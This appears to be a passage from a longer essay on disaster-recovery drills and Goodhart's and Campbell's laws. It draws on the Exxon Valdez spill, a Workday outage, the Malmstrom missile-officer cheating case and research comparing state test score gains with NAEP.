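In *Three Lies We Tell Ourselves about Disaster Recovery*, a talk at SREcon, Alexander (2026) argued that even a tested plan will probably fail in important places. Colette Alexander is president of the Resilience in Software Foundation, which studies how software organisations cope with failure. She begins her slides, USENIX's *3 Lies We Tell Ourselves About Disaster Recovery*, by calling every such plan in the world "bullshit". She then asks how many in the audience would bet $40 that their own plan would work in a real recovery, and raises the stake to $400 and then $4,000.

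The first of her three "lies" is that a plan will work when it is needed because somebody has tested it. The second is that a real disaster will be unambiguous. In her view, operators usually face confusing signs, and small events can grow into large ones. The third is that recovery work is valuable only if the plan goes perfectly. She sees a drill as practice for incidents and a way for people to find out who understands which part of the system, so that they can spread that knowledge.

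She therefore advises companies to write plans that leave responders as much freedom as possible, and to base drills on real past incidents, including the slow realisation that something is wrong. She accepts that a company may need a plan to pass its audits even if the plan would not work.

The point about ambiguity is an especially strong criticism of the invented team's drill, because the referee tells the engineers at the start that the cluster is empty. They never have to find out what they have lost, and in a real failure finding out might take longer than the rebuild. Drill organisers sometimes compress the timing as well. PWSRCAC's *Fall drills and exercises test industry spill response plans*, a report from a citizens' council in Alaska, notes that a drill run in real time was more realistic than others with artificial timeframes.

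That council watches over Prince William Sound, where Alexander found her main example. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989. Alyeska, the company that operated the oil terminal, had a plan for a large spill, and her slides compare it with what happened:

| | Alyeska's plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Size of spill | 200,000 barrels | 240,000 barrels |
| First response, with minimal equipment | Under 5 hours | 12 hours |
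| Arrival of major recovery equipment | 9–17 hours | 1–2 weeks |
| Clean-up time | 2 months | 3 years |
| Oil recovered directly | 100,000 barrels | 16,800–34,000 barrels |
| Oil "naturally dispersed" | 90,000 barrels | 168,000 barrels |
| Oil left unrecovered | 10,000 barrels | About 38,400 barrels |

The real spill was only a fifth larger than the planned one, yet the response took many times longer and recovered at most about a third of the expected oil. The slides cite no source for these figures, but they are consistent with the findings of a separate congressional investigation reported by the Los Angeles Times (1991). A subcommittee found that the equipment barge took more than 14 hours to arrive, compared with five in the plan, and that crews recovered fewer than 3,000 barrels in the first three days. The newspaper also quotes a company briefing from 1988, the year before the spill,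 saying that a fast response to the middle of the sound was "not possible" with the equipment Alyeska had.

In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke suggests how such a plan survives. He studied several catastrophe plans, including those for Prince William Sound, and calls them "fantasy documents". In his view, they had no real chance of success, but they reassured the public and the organisations themselves that somebody was in control. The history of the Alyeska plan partly supports him. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reports that a clean-up firm warned in 1977 that the planned crew of 36 would be too small. It also reports that the Coast Guard expected even a fast team to need at least eight hours to reach the far end of the sound.

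Alyeska denied that it had misled anyone. In testimony in the Alaska Legislature's records, the company said that everyone who reviewed the plan knew that oil from a hypothetical spill would reach the shore even in the best conditions. If so, the authorities approved the plan despite a weakness stated in writing. *A Report to the President* blamed the lack of readiness on complacency after more than 8,700 oil shipments had passed through the sound without a serious accident.

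The spill is strong evidence that a plan can look adequate on paper and fail badly, but weaker evidence for Alexander's claim about tested plans, because state officials had complained for years that Alyeska held too few drills. A team that had practised at sea might have discovered long before 1989 that the barge could not arrive in five hours.

*DEC finds deficiencies with Alyeska spill response* (Associated Press, 1999) reports that state regulators called a surprise drill at the terminal in January 1999 and concluded that nearly all of Alyeska's response workers lacked full training for their jobs. According to Petroleum News, Alyeska replied that its workers were well prepared and that some of the required training was irrelevant, such as helicopter certification for crews who worked at sea. The regulators found gaps that Alyeska might have closed before an announced drill, but missing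 certificates don't prove that a worker couldn't do the job.

### A recovery test that reached live data

Realistic tests are also dangerous. Workday, whose software handles payroll and personnel records for more than 11,500 organisations, was testing its disaster-recovery systems on 13 November 2026. According to International Business Times' *Workday Down?*, services in the recovery environment unexpectedly connected to the live databases and left some data "in an inconsistent state". Workday put some of its systems into maintenance mode while it looked for a fix. Employees of affected customers could not clock in, check their pay or request leave.

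Users began complaining at about 3:45 p.m. Eastern time. Hollywood Life's *Workday Outage* reports Workday's statement that the disruption hit two data centres and that service was back by about 11 a.m. on Saturday, some 19 hours later. Hindustan Times' *Workday outage disrupts thousands of businesses worldwide* adds that the company did not disclose how many customers lost access. Workday also didn't explain in its early notices how the connection came about.

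Workday had good reason to test its disaster recovery. During an earlier interruption in August, its engineers were preparing to switch to it in case they couldn't repair the service in place, according to a notice in Nevada System of Higher Education's *Production Tenants Unavailable* (2026). But a recovery environment has to resemble production closely enough to take over from it, and a wrong connection can do more damage when the two are more alike.

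After an incident like this, a manager will naturally prefer a drill in a sealed environment with a known task and a tested way of undoing it. Google also recommends trying a new test in a sandbox first, but warns that the results may be less realistic because a sandbox can be configured differently from production. The invented team's empty cluster is safe because it contains no customer data and needs no connection to any live system.

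That safety comes from the isolation, however, and the drill would be just as safe if the engineers did not know the task in advance. Companies tend to combine isolation with a fixed task because a fixed task is cheaper to prepare and easier to approve. A company can also hide an unfamiliar fault in a sealed cluster, which is one way to set a task that engineers cannot complete by following a memorised procedure.

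### The case for runbooks

Rehearsing a runbook is still useful. If the company loses an entire cluster, the invented team will restore it in about two days instead of nine. Customers will not care whether the engineers worked out the recovery themselves or followed written steps, and during an outage the engineers should follow written steps if they can. According to O'Reilly's account of DiRT, time pressure and the severity of a live failure amplify mistakes and force people into risky decisions on incomplete information. Decisions that the team has made calmly beforehand don't have to be made under those conditions.

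A good runbook also protects the company from the loss of any one person. Private DevOps argues that a recovery that succeeds because one engineer happened to remember a detail depends on that engineer, who will some day be on a plane. However deep her theory of the stack, it is of little use to the company during the flight, when a tested document that eight people can follow may be very valuable.

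The consultancy defends announced drills on similar grounds. It wants the team to know the date, read the runbook and start in working hours. It says surprise drills at night mostly test whether people will wake up, whereas recoveries usually fail because of missing documents, expired passwords and wrong assumptions about what still works. Engineers need to check for these problems however well they understand the system. Someone who can explain every component of the stack still cannot log in with an expired password, and the simplest way to discover the problem is to walk through the procedure. Private DevOps quotes guidance from Amazon's cloud business that "the only error recovery that works is the path you test frequently".

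The consultancy agrees with the critics that if a drill affects anyone's performance review, somebody will quietly prepare the environment beforehand. This risk grows when a drill's result has consequences. The consultancy's defence of drills applies to those that people use to find faults in their documents, where a long list of problems is a good result.

Rehearsing a procedure helps when the real failure resembles the rehearsed one. The machines have to be in the state the runbook assumes, and the stack has to be close to the version the runbook's writers knew. The people, passwords and stored files the procedure relies on have to be available. Somebody also has to recognise which failure has occurred before starting the procedure.

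How often real losses must match the drill for rehearsal to be worthwhile depends on what else the team could have practised. Suppose the rehearsed team needs two days to recover from a matching loss and eight from any other, while a team that had spent the same hours on varied losses would need four days for either. If *q* is the share of real losses that match, the rehearsed team averages 2*q* + 8(1 − *q*) days, which is below four only when *q* is more than two-thirds. These numbers are invented, but a company could estimate its own *q* by counting how many of its past incidents began in the state that the runbook assumes.

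Such a count would treat all losses as equally important, though some matter more than others. Alyeska officials said after the spill that they had assembled people and equipment only for the most likely accident, which was less than 1% the size of the actual one. A company that rehearses its most frequent failure could likewise have a high *q* and still be unprepared for the loss that would harm it most.

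## Goodhart's law when a drill result carries consequences

The invented team cut its rebuild from nine days to two although nobody's pay depended on the result. If the company offered the engineers a bonus for every point they gained on the drill, or its board agreed to keep relying on AI-written code for as long as the team passed, engineers and managers would have a reason to raise the result whether or not anyone understood the stack better. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell separately described how measures tend to become less reliable when people use them for control or decision-making.

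### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, a think-tank blog post, he was discussing the new policy of setting monetary targets and considered the remark a "throwaway" one. People now usually take the law to mean that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once others gain by raising it.

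Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularities the law concerns are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A company might find, for instance, that the teams with the fastest first rebuilds were also the best at diagnosing real failures. Because these teams had never rehearsed and had nothing to gain, the finding would be a poor guide to teams that had rehearsed five times for a bonus.

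Campbell's law comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a paper the psychologist Donald Campbell presented in 1974 and published in 1976. He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples is an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, which made the count misleading and the service worse.

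Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also compared Chicago's vote count with its census, which people trusted more even though it had few precautions and the vote count had elaborate ones. He thought this was because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently.

For a rebuild drill, Campbell's two claims imply that the team's time will become unreliable and that the engineers' ordinary learning will suffer. An engineer who would once have spent an afternoon tracing an odd scheduler fault out of curiosity might drop it if no drill is likely to include it.

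### Four ways a result can come apart from understanding

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms that can cause a measure to diverge from the goal it stands for. Here the goal is understanding and the measure is the drill result.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest mechanism regressional. If a score is understanding plus random noise, anyone who picks the highest scores is also selecting for luck. Suppose a company with 20 teams chooses the highest scorer to lead all its future recoveries. That team probably understands its stack better than most, but it also probably had no disk fail during its drill. If understanding and luck are independent, follow bell curves and contribute equally to the spread of scores, then a team that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points above average in understanding. This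 happens even if nobody changes their behaviour, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it.

The extremal mechanism appears when people push a measure beyond the range where its relation to the goal has been observed. A drop in rebuild time from nine days to four might come mainly from engineers finding faults faster. But if the machines alone need 1.5 days, a team under pressure to get from 2 days to 1.6 has hardly any diagnosis left to speed up. It has to save time on typing and handovers, so the fastest of these very fast teams is probably the one with the best scripts.

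In the causal mechanism, the person who relies on a measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speed to place windmills and builds so many that they change the wind. In a drill, engineers who understand their stack tend to write good notes, which lead to a quick rebuild. A well-meaning manager who notices this might have Claude write excellent notes for every team. Rebuilds would speed up without any engineer trying to game the drill, but the times would no longer depend on whether the engineers could have written the notes themselves.

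The adversarial mechanism needs somebody with aims of their own. One version is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed live ones. In a drill, an engineer whose bonus depends on the result could train the model on the right answers to the referee's fixed list of requests. The model might then pass even if the new data pipeline had garbled much of the other training data.

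These mechanisms need different remedies. Averaging several drills would reduce the effect of luck, but it would not stop an engineer from training the model on the referee's list. Withdrawing the bonus would remove her motive, but the times would still be uninformative if every team had Claude's notes.

### Practice, narrowed preparation, staging and cheating

A manager who sees a suspiciously good result also needs to know what the engineers did, because there are at least four possibilities and they call for different responses.

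A practice effect is any gain that comes from having done the task before. It can occur without incentive or intention. An engineer who spent a morning on the circular dependency in round one will remember it in round two, whether or not she is paid a bonus. Removing the bonus therefore doesn't prevent practice effects, and the only way to avoid them is to set a task the team hasn't done.

In narrowed preparation, engineers spend their time studying what they expect in the drill and neglect everything else. They may do this for a bonus or because a manager has asked them to get ready. It breaks no rule, and a company that punished them for it would be punishing them for work it had paid them to do.

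Staging changes the conditions of the drill. A manager might freeze all changes to the stack for two weeks beforehand, or pick a week when all eight engineers are in the office. The engineers know no more than before, but the drill is now easier than the loss it simulates. The invented team was also staging when it compiled the libraries before round four.

An engineer cheats when she breaks a rule, for example by consulting an AI model on her phone or getting hold of the referee's list. What counts as cheating depends on the rules, so using the compiled libraries would have been cheating if the referee had banned files prepared in advance.

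Practice and narrowed preparation can both improve engineers' understanding of part of the stack, while staging and cheating usually improve little besides the drill result.

### Why a bonus draws hours away from study

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of narrowed effort. In their multitask model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Doing more of one task makes it harder to do more of another, so if the employer raises the reward for a measured task, the worker shifts effort towards it and away from an unmeasured one, even when the unmeasured task is worth more to the employer. The best reward for the measured task is therefore lower than it would be if that task were the whole job, and it can be zero. Paying no bonus makes sense only because the model assumes that workers will put in some effort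 for a fixed salary.

Suppose a team has 100 hours to prepare for a drill. Each hour spent studying the stack adds 0.2 points on any drill, while each hour of rehearsal adds 0.5 points on the expected drill and none on a changed one. If the team rehearses for *R* hours and studies for the rest, it gains 0.2(100 − *R*) + 0.5*R* = 20 + 0.3*R* points on the expected drill and 0.2(100 − *R*) = 20 − 0.2*R* points on a changed one.

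| Hours of rehearsal | Hours of study | Points gained on the expected drill | Points gained on a changed drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 33⅓ | 66⅔ | 30 | 13⅓ |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

A manager who demands a gain of 30 points cannot get it from study alone. Setting 20 + 0.3*R* equal to 30 gives *R* = 33⅓, so the team must rehearse for at least that many hours, even if it spends all its remaining hours studying. A team that wants to do as little work as possible would reach 30 points by rehearsing for 60 hours and not studying at all.

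Paying the team by the point makes this worse, because each hour it moves from study to rehearsal adds 0.3 points to its score on the expected drill. The team therefore rehearses for all 100 hours and gains 50 points on that drill but none on any other. A manager comparing that gain with the 20 points gained by a team that only studied would wrongly reward the team that rehearsed.

The company could change some drills without warning. If *p* is the share of changed drills, an hour of rehearsal earns 0.5(1 − *p*) points on average, while an hour of study still earns 0.2. Study pays better only when *p* is more than 60%. If the company changed one drill in four, a team that cared only about its bonus would still rehearse for all 100 hours. The company could instead pay more for points on changed drills. If it paid three times the normal rate for those points, study would pay better once more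 than a third of drills were changed.

The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that the hundredth hour of rehearsal is worth as much as the first. Returns would more likely diminish. Suppose the first hour of rehearsal is worth 0.5 points and each later hour is worth 0.005 points less than the one before. A team paid by the point would rehearse for 60 hours, until another hour was worth only 0.2 points, and study for the remaining 40. It would then gain 8 points on a changed drill instead of none, but the bonus would still have diverted more than half of its time from study.

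The 60% threshold also assumes that rehearsal does not transfer at all. This is extreme, since even the abacus pupils in Hatano's study got better at arithmetic on paper. If an hour of rehearsal added 0.1 points on a changed drill, study would add more points on average than rehearsal only when changed drills made up more than 75% of the total. The company would also have less reason to object, because rehearsal would help prepare the team for other losses. If rehearsal added 0.2 points or more on a changed drill, study would have no advantage on either kind of drill and the conflict would disappear.

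The example also leaves out the engineers' interest in their own system. An engineer who valued an hour of study for its own sake at more than 0.3 points would study anyway. To use a model like this, a company would have to estimate all these quantities, which is hard to do without running changed drills.

### The missile officers at Malmstrom

In early 2014, the Air Force revealed that many launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their proficiency tests. Malmstrom is one of three US bases with 150 nuclear missiles each. The Defense Department (2014) published the transcript of a briefing on the investigation, given by Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, and Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the nuclear missile and bomber forces.

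Each officer took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90%, but officers felt they had to score 100%, and James said that promotion had sometimes depended on the scores alone.

Investigators discovered the cheating by accident, when a drug inquiry led them to search officers' phones. They found signs that it had gone on from November 2011 to November 2013. By March 2014, 100 officers were under investigation in a wing with roughly 200 launch officers. The main inquiry reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* shows that 71 of those 79 officers had sent or received answers, three had asked for answers without getting any, and five had known about the sharing and kept quiet. Investigators nicknamed the four officers at the centre of the exchange "the librarians", according to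 PBS's *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (2014).

Wilson said none of the officers had needed the answers to pass, and they had cheated to get perfect scores. A retest gives the first claim some support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 472 launch officers from across the force retook the exam that January and 95.6% passed, about the usual rate. But the officers then under suspicion did not take the retest, so it doesn't show how they would have done without help.

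The investigation report, quoted at length in *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), attributed the cheating to much more than a few dishonest people. Senior leaders wanted a "zero defect" culture. Nothing happens when a shift in a launch centre goes well, so commanders had little besides test scores to distinguish one officer from another, and the scores were convenient. Commanders also wanted high averages to show their superiors that their units were ready for inspection. The officers thought the tests had little to do with the job. They worked in teams but sat the tests alone, and nobody had told them clearly where helping a colleague ended and cheating began.

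Some commanders may have tolerated the help. The investigators found no commander who took part in the cheating or knew its specific forms. Yet Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that 60.2% of surveyed officers agreed, at least to some extent, that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour. One officer told the investigators that "leadership pretends that cheating is not happening".

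Campbell's second claim also fits the case. The monthly sessions were meant to keep officers' skills fresh between formal evaluations, but they had become evaluations themselves. Because any error could damage a career, officers came to believe that looking for their own mistakes was counterproductive. Commanders also could no longer use the scores to rank officers, because everyone was expected to score 100%.

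It is harder to say how much of the cheating the pressure caused. Wilson thought the cheating would probably never have happened without the four officers at the centre. Fujii-Takamoto replies that a few bad individuals cannot account for so many other cases. Officers at the other two missile bases had similar attitudes to their tests, but investigators found no cheating there. That is weak evidence against the pressure as a cause, because investigators relied on surveys, interviews and focus groups at those bases, whereas at Malmstrom they had messages from officers' phones. The case shows that cheating can involve a large part of a unit and go on for two years before an unrelated inquiry exposes it, but not how often demands for perfection lead to cheating.

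A five-day rebuild is harder to fake than a 30-question test because nobody can send a working training stack in a text message. But someone could still send the referee's list of requests or the location of a hidden fault.

### Drills that nobody takes seriously

A manager could object that a drill without consequences wastes five days. Eight engineers with other deadlines will do the minimum, and by the second day somebody will have called two of them back to their normal work. If the team then fails, an observer can't tell whether the engineers didn't understand the stack or didn't try. Campbell's comparison with the census won't reassure the manager, because the census stayed trustworthy while politicians made little use of it, whereas a company pays for a drill in order to act on the result.

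This is a good argument for some consequences, but not for paying by the point. Without tying pay to scores, a company can require the engineers to take part, keep other work away from them for the week and insist that they repair every fault they find. A team that has to fit repairs around its usual work has a reason to find fewer faults, so the company would also need to set aside hours for repairs.

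The Air Force took a middle course. It kept the tests and the 90% pass mark, but Wilson said it would record only whether an officer had passed. An officer who could score 93% unaided would gain nothing by cheating to reach 100%, though one who expected 85% would still gain by cheating. The Air Force also planned to give more weight to how crews performed at work. Over a 17-month cycle, each crew member would take an open-book test and a closed-book test, handle an emergency in a simulator and work a real shift while an evaluator watched. The briefing has no results to show whether these plans reduced cheating.

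Engineers may also try hard without a bonus, as Holmström and Milgrom's model allows. Someone who will be on call for the serving stack next month has a reason to find out what she doesn't know. A colleague who expects Claude to handle the failures has less reason to, and he may be the person whose understanding the company most needs to test.

Removing the engineers' bonuses still leaves the stakes in place if the company itself needs a pass. At Malmstrom, the commanders faced inspections of their own. If a board will restrict the use of AI after a failed drill, a manager could make a pass more likely without asking anyone to cheat, by choosing the empty cluster again and holding the drill in a week when every specialist is available. One precaution is to have people who gain nothing from a pass choose the task and judge the result. Malmstrom lacked that separation because staff on the base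 both wrote the tests and took them.

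## Evidence from schools: test scores that rise faster than learning

School systems have attached rewards and penalties to test results for decades. In the United States, a sample of pupils in every state also takes a second test that has little consequence for them or their schools. Researchers can therefore check whether gains on the tests that carry rewards and penalties also appear on the second test, and they have done so often enough to estimate how much the gains differ.

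### What an exam samples

An exam, like a rebuild drill, tests only a sample of a larger domain. A reading test may use six passages, but parents want to know whether their child can read everything else she will come across. A higher score means she reads better only if she would also have scored higher on six other passages.

Suppose a mathematics course has 100 topics and the exam has one question on each of 20 of them. Pupils who know 50 topics, spread evenly over the course, will score about 50%. If the exam covers the same 20 topics every year, their teacher can move lesson time to those topics from the other 80. The next year's pupils know 18 of the tested topics and 32 of the others. They score 90%, although they still know 50 topics in all and would score about 50% on an exam drawn at random from the whole course. At a second school, pupils go from knowing 50 topics to knowing 60,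 again spread evenly, and score about 60% on either exam. The first school reports a gain of 40 percentage points and the second a gain of about 10, although only the second school's pupils know more than before.

The first school's pupils have got better at the 20 topics, so the exam result is accurate for those topics, but it would be a mistake to assume that they also improved at the other 80. *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reports a talk by Daniel Koretz, a Harvard researcher who has studied such gains for much of his career. Koretz said that if officials tell people that performance on the tested sample is what matters, "that's what they worry about".

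### Comparing two tests

The second test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government sponsors. According to *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils in about 100 schools for each state, grade and subject. It reports results for states and some large districts, but not for schools or individual pupils, so a teacher would get no credit for preparing a class for it. State tests cover nearly all pupils and produce a result for every school, which the state may use to reward or penalise the school.

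The two tests use different scales, so researchers convert each gain into standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread, and then subtract the NAEP gain from the state gain. A gain of 0.08 standard deviations would move a pupil in the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile.

The remaining difference measures score inflation only if the tests cover the same domain and similar groups of pupils take them each year with about the same effort. There must also be enough pupils to keep chance from hiding the difference. Each of these conditions has caused problems in practice.

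### Kentucky's reading scores

In the 1990s Kentucky ran a test called the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). According to Education Week (1998), teachers were promised money for better results, and schools faced rewards and sanctions. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron asked whether the state's large gains reflected real learning.

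The contrast is plainest in fourth-grade reading, where scores rose sharply on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. The designers of KIRIS meant it to measure much the same skills as NAEP, so scores on the two tests should have moved more or less together. Cech quotes Koretz's conclusion that "the gains in the state test were bogus".

Kentucky's teachers partly agreed. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, surveyed them about the first gains at their schools. The teachers said they had made broad changes to their teaching as well as preparing pupils for the test, but they credited the gains much more to preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. These are only opinions, though the teachers had an obvious reason to credit their teaching instead.

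Kentucky's average NAEP score in fourth-grade reading did rise later, from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. Chance would rarely produce a gain of 5.9 points with a standard error of 2.1. But NAEP had also excluded more pupils with disabilities or limited English. The excluded pupils made up 3.9% of the weighted sample in 1994 and 8.9% in 1998, and excluding weak readers raises an average. Lauress Wise estimated the effect of the exclusions using results from KIRIS, which all fourth graders took. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the gain remained the same size.

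Kentucky's children may well have become better readers, but NAEP scores showed no sign of it in the years when scores on the state test, KIRIS, first showed large gains. A legislator who looked only at KIRIS in 1994 would have thought the reform had already worked.

### Texas, question by question

Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared state tests with NAEP more widely and found considerable score inflation in several states, including some with quite different testing systems.

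Jacob then looked at Texas, where politicians spoke of a "Texas miracle" in the 1990s. Minority pupils had made large gains on the state's test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, but much smaller ones on NAEP. Jacob used data on individual questions to check whether differences between the tests explained the gap. Some NAEP questions require a written answer, for example, and others allow a calculator or a ruler, but these particular differences did not explain it. Differences in the skills and formats on the two tests explained the gap for fourth graders but not for eighth graders.

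Whether the fourth-grade result vindicates the state scores depends on what Texas claimed. If pupils improved mainly on the skills that the state tested, it would have been right to say that they had learned those skills, but wrong to say that they had become as much better at mathematics as their scores suggested. The same was true of the pupils who knew 18 of the 20 tested topics. The eighth-grade gap is harder to excuse, because something other than the mix of skills and formats must have raised the state scores or held down the NAEP scores. The comparison cannot show what that was.

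### What teachers do with a predictable test

"Teaching to the test" can mean several things. A teacher can spend more time on the topics that usually come up, which researchers call reallocation. She can coach pupils on incidental features of the questions. If the area question always shows a rectangle, for example, pupils can learn to multiply the two numbers on the page without knowing what area is. She can also cheat by showing pupils the actual questions. A school can also raise its results by concentrating on particular pupils or moving its best teachers into the grades that the state tests.

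Reallocation and coaching work only if teachers can guess what will be on the test. *Teaching to the Test in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014) examined how predictable tests were under No Child Left Behind, a federal law of the early 2000s that made states test pupils and hold schools to account for the results. It analysed individual questions from mathematics and English tests in three states. Each state had a long list of standards for pupils to meet, but its tests regularly emphasised some and left others out, so a few standards accounted for a large share of the points. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more weight in earlier years.

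One would expect this pattern if teachers had studied past papers and planned their lessons accordingly. It isn't proof, since a standard might come up every year because it is central to the subject, and pupils would then know it better anyway. But unlike a comparison with NAEP, the study connects the pattern of results to a feature of the test that its designers could change.

### Fifteen years of state trends

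The gap between gains on state tests and gains on NAEP is small in any one period but persistent. reardon and colleagues report two earlier estimates for two-year trends. Ho (2007) found that gains on state tests exceeded gains on NAEP by an average of 0.08 standard deviations across 26 states in 2003–05, and Jacob found about the same gap in four states in the 1990s.

Their own study covers reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8 from 2009 to 2024. They compared 628 state trends with the corresponding NAEP trends, using only cases in which a state had kept its test and pass marks comparable for two years. The average gap was 0.05 standard deviations, smaller than in the earlier studies. This could mean less inflation, but the new study also covers different states and years and uses a different method.

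| Period | Average change on NAEP | Average change on state tests | Gap | Matched trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | +0.026 | +0.094 | 0.068 | 133 |
| 2011–13 | +0.033 | +0.043 | 0.009 | 142 |
| 2013–15 | −0.033 | +0.053 | 0.086 | 26 |
| 2015–17 | −0.013 | +0.023 | 0.036 | 105 |
| 2017–19 | −0.035 | +0.019 | 0.055 | 93 |
| 2022–24 | −0.006 | +0.044 | 0.049 | 129 |

The changes are in standard deviations, and small mismatches are due to rounding. In every period shown from 2013 on, state test scores rose while NAEP scores fell. The table leaves out 2019–22, a three-year period that included the pandemic. Both scores fell sharply then, state scores slightly more.

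A gap of 0.05 would move the middle pupil only to the 52nd percentile. But if it recurred for ten years on an unchanged test, it would add up to 0.25, enough to make that pupil look like one at the 60th.

Good teaching may explain some of the gap. States choose their own content, and a school that teaches its state's curriculum well should do better on the state's test than on one written to a national framework. Reardon and colleagues therefore report the 0.05 figure without calling it inflation. They list teaching to the test, selective teaching and cheating as other possible causes, but their data can't separate these from good teaching of the state's content.

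Imprecision is another innocent explanation for the disagreement between the tests, and it works better for single states than for the average. NAEP tests only a sample of students, so its two-year trends are noisy. Their reliability is only 0.45, meaning that less than half of the variation between states' observed trends reflects real differences. State tests cover nearly everyone, but the questions change each year and the link between one year's scale and the next is inexact, so the researchers put the reliability of state trends at between 0.49 and 0.61. After correcting for unreliability, they found a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between the true trends on the two tests. The uncorrected figure for the years since 2015 was 0.58, so some of the apparent disagreement was noise.

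This kind of noise should push the difference up about as often as down, so it is unlikely to explain an average gap over hundreds of comparisons. But it could easily explain the gap in one state, because the typical error in a single NAEP trend is about 0.047, nearly as large as the average gap.

A test with inflated scores can still be informative to someone who knows how inflated they usually are. For the years since 2015, the study's figures give this rule for predicting a state's NAEP change from the change on its own test:

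predicted NAEP change = −0.018 + 0.26 × (state change − 0.029)

The first number is the average change on NAEP and the last is the average change on state tests. If a state's own test rises by 0.10, the rule predicts a NAEP change of almost zero. These predictions have a typical error of 0.033, which is smaller than the error in NAEP's own estimate for a single state. Using both tests reduces the error to 0.027. But the rule doesn't always hold for other years. When Reardon and colleagues predicted NAEP changes for periods they had left out of the calculation, the typical difference from the observed change ranged from 0.030 to 0.057.

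### Is lax security the real cause?

Richard Phelps, a longtime defender of standardised testing, thinks researchers have blamed the wrong thing. His argument in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies* (2017) starts with John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia who noticed in the 1980s that his poor rural district claimed above-average scores on standardised tests. Cannell found that every state using such tests made the same claim. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

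Later researchers cited Cannell's findings as evidence that high stakes inflate scores. Phelps replies that, with one exception in Texas, the tests Cannell analysed had no formal stakes. Schools bought them from publishers, gave them to their own pupils and often reused the same questions for years. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, gives the example of South Carolina, which sealed the booklets for its graduation exam and brought in outsiders to supervise it. Teachers could read the booklets for the commercial test, which had the suspiciously high scores, before test day. Cannell himself blamed dishonesty and lax security. Phelps adds that university admission tests and licensing exams, which have very high stakes but also tight security and changing questions, show no sign of inflation.

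Phelps is right that formal stakes can't explain most of Cannell's results, but his evidence that test security explains them is weaker. Cannell reported no inflation in South Carolina's secure exams, and Phelps infers that there was none, but Cannell gave no data on those exams. Phelps also ran a regression on the 20 states with enough data and found no significant effect of security (p = 0.61). Other things being equal, states with high-stakes tests had about 6.5 percentage points less inflation. That difference is large compared with the average of around 10 points, but it is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.085). Phelps calls the analysis crude and a poor test of Cannell's explanation, because he had no direct measure of cheating and some states may have described the security of a different test.

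Phelps also criticizes a 1991 experiment by Koretz and three colleagues. A school district had switched from one commercial test to another after 1986. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools and found that mathematics results on the district's current test did not carry over well to the old one. Phelps objects that they never named the district or the tests, so nobody can repeat the study. He adds that the schools' teaching could have changed in four years.

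The complaint about secrecy doesn't apply to the later studies, which name their states and use NAEP, a test Phelps himself lists as secure and free of inflation. The later studies also concern tests with real consequences. They don't rule out cheating, because teachers often give state tests to their own classes, and cheating in Atlanta went on for ten years before anyone in authority tried to stop it. The predictability study is slight evidence against cheating as the explanation, because a teacher who corrects pupils' answers afterwards has no obvious reason to favour the standards that were tested most often in the past.

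Phelps doubts that coaching can do much. He cites a review of 21 studies, which found that coaching raised scores on the SAT, a university admission test, by 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics. He calls this virtually nothing, which may be true for a university applicant. But both figures are larger than the average two-year gap between state tests and NAEP, so coaching effects of this size could account for that gap.

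### When pupils don't try

Phelps also objects to the comparison itself. He argues that pupils have no reason to care about a low-stakes test, so researchers should not use its results to judge a test on which pupils do try. He cites more than a dozen studies of motivation on low-stakes tests.

Low effort distorts score trends less than score levels. If pupils make the same half-hearted attempt at NAEP every year, their scores will be too low each time, but the change between years will still be about right. Effort would create a gap between the trends only if it fell on NAEP or rose on the state test. A rise on the state test is quite likely when a state first attaches consequences to it. The extra marks would then come from trying harder, without any coaching. They would still count as score inflation, because the pupils would know no more than before, but the state would be wrong to blame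 its teachers for the gap.

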